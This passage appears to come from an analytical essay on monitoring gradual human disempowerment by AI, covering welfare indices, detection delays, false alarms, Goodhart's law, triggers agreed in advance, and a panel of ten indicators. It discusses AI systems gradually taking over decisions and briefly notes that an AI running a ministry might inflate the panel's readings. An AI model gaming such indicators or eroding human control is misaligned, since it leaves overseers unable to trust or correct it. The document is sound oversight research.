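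Joel Mokyr tried to estimate weights rather than choose them. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case*, he measured how living standards moved with the consumption of a few key goods between 1855 and 1900, then used that relationship to infer living standards from 1790 to 1850. The results favoured the pessimists. The method works only if the relationship was the same in both periods. An AI index with weights estimated from 1990 to 2020 would have a similar weakness, because growing economies needed people in those decades and AI might end that need.

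### Measuring welfare in units of consumption

Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong took their method from the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, who published it in 2016. Jones and Klenow ask how much everyone's consumption would have to change in one place or year to make life there as good, on average, as life in another. For two years in the same country, a simple version of their formula is:

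log λ = log(c₁ ÷ c₀) + [v(l₁) − v(l₀)] − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²) + [(e₁ − e₀) ÷ e₀] × u₁

Here c is average consumption, l is leisure, v is the value people place on leisure, σ measures how unequal consumption is, e is life expectancy and u₁ is the value of a year of life in the later year. If λ is 1.10, the change is worth as much as a 10% rise in everyone's consumption.

Suppose average consumption rises by 20%, life expectancy goes from 80 to 81, leisure stays the same and σ rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If a year of life is worth 5 on this scale, the terms are 0.182 for consumption, −0.14 for inequality and 0.0625 for longer life. They add up to about 0.105, so λ is 1.11. Greater inequality cancels about three-quarters of the gain from higher consumption, and longer life makes up for part of that loss.

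The weights in Jones and Klenow's welfare measure are easier to defend than the HDI's because they come from evidence about what people want, such as how much they will pay to reduce their risk of death. Jones and Klenow found that France's GDP per person was about 67% of America's but its welfare was 92%, because French people lived longer and had more leisure, and inequality was lower.

The formula has no term for influence. An economist could add one by asking how much consumption people would give up to keep their vote, but each person's answer would be a poor guide to what influence is worth to everyone together. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter might reasonably sell hers for $100. If 50 million voters did the same, they would hand over the government for $5 billion.

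### The United Nations' work beyond GDP

The UN has been moving towards a panel of indicators to use alongside GDP. Its 2023 policy brief *Valuing What Counts* proposed 10 to 20 key indicators and listed well-being and agency among the outcomes to measure. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states asked for an independent expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators. The secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed the group in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as chairs.

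New rules for national accounts are a more technical change but may matter as much to anyone monitoring AI. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them in March 2025, and countries are due to introduce them around the end of the decade. The rules recommend showing AI separately within software and give more prominence to income after depreciation. Statistics offices could then publish some of the AI figures that they now have to piece together.

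The UN's concept of agency mostly covers people's control over their own lives and their part in government. The UN did not design it to show whether a ministry can still overrule its software, so anyone monitoring disempowerment would have to add indicators for that.

### When comfort cancels lost influence

Suppose a monitor scores welfare and influence at 100 each in the first year and gives them equal weight. The table compares three ways of combining later scores.

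| Welfare | Influence | Ordinary average | Geometric average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 87 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 10 | 205 | 63 | 10 |

With an ordinary average, a 50% gain in welfare offsets the loss of half of people's influence, so the index doesn't change. In the last row, the index has doubled even though people have lost nine-tenths of their influence. A geometric average (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), which the HDI has used since 2010, penalises imbalance. But a geometric average still shows no change when welfare doubles and influence halves. Influence cannot fall below zero, while consumption has no obvious ceiling, so fast growth can offset almost any loss of influence in the index, short of a total one.

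Taking the lower score prevents gains in welfare from offsetting a loss of influence. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar rule for basic liberties, which he thought a reasonably well-off society should not exchange for economic gains. The rule also has a practical justification, because people need influence to defend their welfare later and may be unable to buy it back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could mask the shift in power, and an index that let welfare offset influence would help to mask it.

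The case against the rule is that people make this trade all the time, often for good reasons. Under the rule, a country that used AI to end child poverty but gave up a little control over its tax office would show only a loss. The result also depends entirely on the lowest score, which may be the one with the worst data. With ten indicators instead of two, at least one would nearly always be falling.

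It is better to keep welfare and influence separate and set a floor for each. Above the floors, voters can decide how to trade one against the other. *Augmented Human Development* (2021) shows the problem with merging them. It combines political and civil liberties with health, education and material living standards in one index. Readers can still recover the separate parts, but newspapers would probably report only the total. Averages can also hide groups that are left behind. *Growth or stagnation* (Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez, 2021) found that men's welfare in the Spanish industrial town of Alcoy rose by 40 percentage points between 1860 and 1910, but farm workers largely missed the gains.

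### How long a slow loss takes to show

A panel is useful only if it shows a loss while people can still do something about it. Suppose the labour share falls by 0.3 points a year, and each published reading has an independent error of about 0.5 points. A common test for a real trend is whether the estimated fall is at least twice its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the estimate. For n evenly spaced readings with an error of s:

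standard error of the trend = s ÷ √[n(n² − 1) ÷ 12]

With five annual readings, the standard error is 0.5 ÷ √10, or 0.16 points a year, and the fall of 0.3 points a year is only 1.9 times as large. A sixth reading raises the ratio to 2.5, which is enough to pass the test. Quarterly readings with the same error would pass after three years instead of five, because the fall is 0.075 points a quarter and 13 readings reduce the standard error to 0.037.

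| Fall in the labour share | Annual readings needed | Quarterly readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points a year | 6, over five years | 13, over three years |
| 1 point a year | 3, over two years | 6, over 15 months |
| 3 points a year | 2, over one year | 3, over six months |

These figures are optimistic. With 13 quarterly readings, the estimate has only about an even chance of passing the test, and reaching an 80% chance takes 17 readings, or four years. Quarterly errors are also not independent. A temporary jump in profits can last for a year, and four quarterly readings then contain little more information than one annual reading.

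AI changes much faster than this. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the cost of a given benchmark score would fall about 2,200-fold in three years. By the time a government that waited for a clear trend in the labour share saw one, agencies and firms might have replaced their AI systems several times and dismissed the staff who knew the old procedures.

Some other measures respond sooner. The shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs grew from 15% to 19% in less than a year, and an agency can run a test with planted errors in a week. A monitor should use quick measures like these to decide when to investigate, and slower ones such as the labour share to check whether the loss is widespread and lasting.

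### Revisions and false alarms

The figures may also change after publication. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that American employers had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it first reported. An alarm based on the original figures would have come late.

Changes in definition can be worse. In 2013 American statisticians began to count research and development as investment, which raised GDP and profits but not pay, so the measured labour share fell. Dongya Koh and colleagues calculated in 2020 that treating software, research and similar products as investment accounted for the whole decline they observed in the American labour share. The new UN rules will have a similar effect because they count data as an asset. If that added 2% to GDP and nothing to pay, a labour share of 60% would fall to 58.8%, the same drop as four years of decline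 at 0.3 points a year.

A monitoring office should keep every figure as first published and test its alarms on those figures, since they are all it would have had at the time. When a definition changes, it should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for several years.

The more indicators a panel has, the more false alarms it will raise. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Requiring two alarms in the same year cuts that to about 9%, and requiring three cuts it to about 1%. But indicators are rarely independent. A recession would lower pay, tax revenue and young people's employment together, so three alarms could have the same cause. It is safer to require alarms from different parts of the panel, for example one about pay and one about who makes decisions.

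A change in who is counted can also cause a false alarm, just as migration to unhealthy towns could lower average life expectancy even while it rose in both town and country. Suppose ten agencies catch 80% of planted errors, and ten more then join the scheme with a rate of 50%. Even if all twenty improve by five points, the average drops from 80% to 70%.

### When an indicator becomes a target

People who are judged by an indicator have a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy. A bank that must keep people on its credit committee can appoint three who approve whatever the AI recommends, and its coalition count will still look good. A government under pressure over living costs can subsidise only the items in the official basket of basic needs.

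Governments have also interfered with the statistics. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics office, and for years afterwards official inflation was far below most independent estimates. The low figures saved the government money because it had issued bonds whose value rose with official inflation. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the data in 2013.

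An independent office with its own budget would be harder to pressure. It could also keep some tests unpredictable by changing the kind of planted error each time and choosing agencies at random. No manager's bonus should depend on the results. If an AI system helps run a ministry, the ministry should not train or instruct it to improve the panel's readings, because the system might improve them without making people any better off.

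### Triggers agreed in advance

When an indicator worsens, the people responsible for it can usually find a reason to wait for another reading. A trigger agreed in advance makes that harder. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed a trigger for American recessions so that the government could send people money without a long debate. It goes off when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule had an excellent record until the summer of 2024, when it went off and no recession followed. Sahm had warned that it might mislead this time, because unemployment was rising partly as more people looked for work.

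The lesson for AI is that the response should suit the strength of the evidence. A simple rule is to act when:

chance that the loss is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent

If keeping a reserve of trained staff costs £4 million a year and could prevent £200 million of harm, a 2% chance of that harm is enough to justify it. If banning AI from a whole class of decisions would cost £5 billion and prevent £20 billion of harm, the chance should be above 25%. An agency could therefore be required to investigate and keep a reserve of staff after a weak signal, but to stop handing over more decisions, or take some back, only after stronger evidence.

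Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The levels would depend on what makes decisions in each area legitimate and reversible. As alarm triggers, these minimums have a large advantage over statistical trends because they don't require years of data. For example, if a committee's human members must be able to both pass and block any motion without AI votes, observers can tell immediately whether a change in membership breaks that rule.

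Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That means keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. One way to put a number on it is:

restoration time = (staff needed − staff available) ÷ staff trained per month

Suppose a benefits agency needs 400 caseworkers to decide every claim without AI. It has 60 left and can train ten a month, so returning to fully human decisions would take 34 months. Claimants cannot wait that long. But if 100 caseworkers could handle the most urgent claims, the agency could restore that part of the service in four months. If claimants can manage without it for three months, the agency must keep at least 70 caseworkers, and the alarm should go off when the number drops below that.

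The formula works only if the agency still has people who can teach the work. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars around 2000 and started again in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. It could restart because plenty of people still knew how. If every benefits agency in the world adopted AI at about the same time, there might be nobody left to teach the work. A monitor should therefore total the remaining expertise across the whole profession as well as in each agency.

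### Would people revolt first?

Panels and triggers may be unnecessary if the people who lose out protest loudly enough. *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička's critique of August 2026, argues that gradual scenarios wrongly treat society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He expects displaced workers to organise, and points out that many will be skilled professionals who are good at it. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

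Jedlička also thinks that people could react to very powerful AI before it arrives. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which their response to its expected arrival becomes strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it.

British history partly supports Jedlička. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, acted when Britain had only a few thousand power looms and the great majority of weavers still worked by hand. They raised the alarm early relative to the spread of the machines. But Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death and sending thousands of troops, and handloom weavers' pay kept falling. Jedlička accepts that suppression could delay change for decades or permanently settle a society's path. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make suppression easier.

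Unrest is also very hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, one will join if one other person has started, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first rioter acts alone and nobody joins him. A survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds. Jedlička himself says disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest erupted "out of the blue".

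Protest also depends on what people believe. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a layoff matters less than whether the public blames AI for it. People might therefore protest against AI after an ordinary recession, but not when AI systems take over government ministries and a comfortable state payment replaces their wages. Unrest could be a good early warning of absolute disempowerment, at least where people are free to protest, but it is a poor warning of relative disempowerment, in which most people have little to complain about.

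His critique is still a good reason to track resistance and its results. If strikes, court cases and new laws regularly change how firms and governments use AI, people have kept some influence, and the gradual scenarios look less likely. A successful response will also make the original alarm look false, because the predicted loss will not happen. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments, so a monitor could compare places that acted on a warning with similar places that did not.

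### A panel of ten indicators

The thresholds in this table are starting points that a monitoring office would need to test on past data and adjust before relying on them. The delay is the time between a change and a reasonably clear reading.

| Indicator | What it detects | Blind spot | Delay | Reading that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households that cannot afford a basic basket | Absolute disempowerment | Losses among people well above the line | Months to a year | Rises two years running while GDP grows |
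| Real earnings per adult aged 25 to 54, counting people without jobs as zero | Loss of pay and work | Income from property and the state | Six months to a year | Falls for a year outside a recession |
| Labour share after depreciation | Income moving from workers to owners | Who the owners are, and whether AI is the cause | Three to six years if the fall is slow | Falls by two points in three years, mostly within industries that use AI heavily |
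| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | Firms no longer hiring beginners | Small firms, and the effects of disrupted schooling | Months | The gap widens in both payroll records and official surveys |
| Midlife deaths by cause | Harm that income figures miss | Loss of influence among healthy people | One year to several | Deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs rise three years running |
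| Share of tax that comes from wages and household spending, excluding tax paid out of benefits | Governments needing their people less | Whether people can use that need as leverage | One to two years | Falls by five points in five years as revenue from AI profits grows |
| Output lost when staff are absent or on strike | Employers needing their workers less | Workers who never strike | Irregular, often years | A similar absence costs half as much output as it did five years earlier |
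| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch and correct | Human review that exists only on paper | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Weeks | Below half, or falling in two tests in a row |
| Decisions that people can pass and block without AI votes | AI systems gaining formal power | Human members who all follow the same AI's advice | None, if bodies must report changes | Any loss of this power in government, the military or critical infrastructure |
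| Time needed to restore essential services without AI | Delegation becoming irreversible | Competition that makes a return too costly | Up to a year, with annual drills | Longer than the people who depend on the service can wait |
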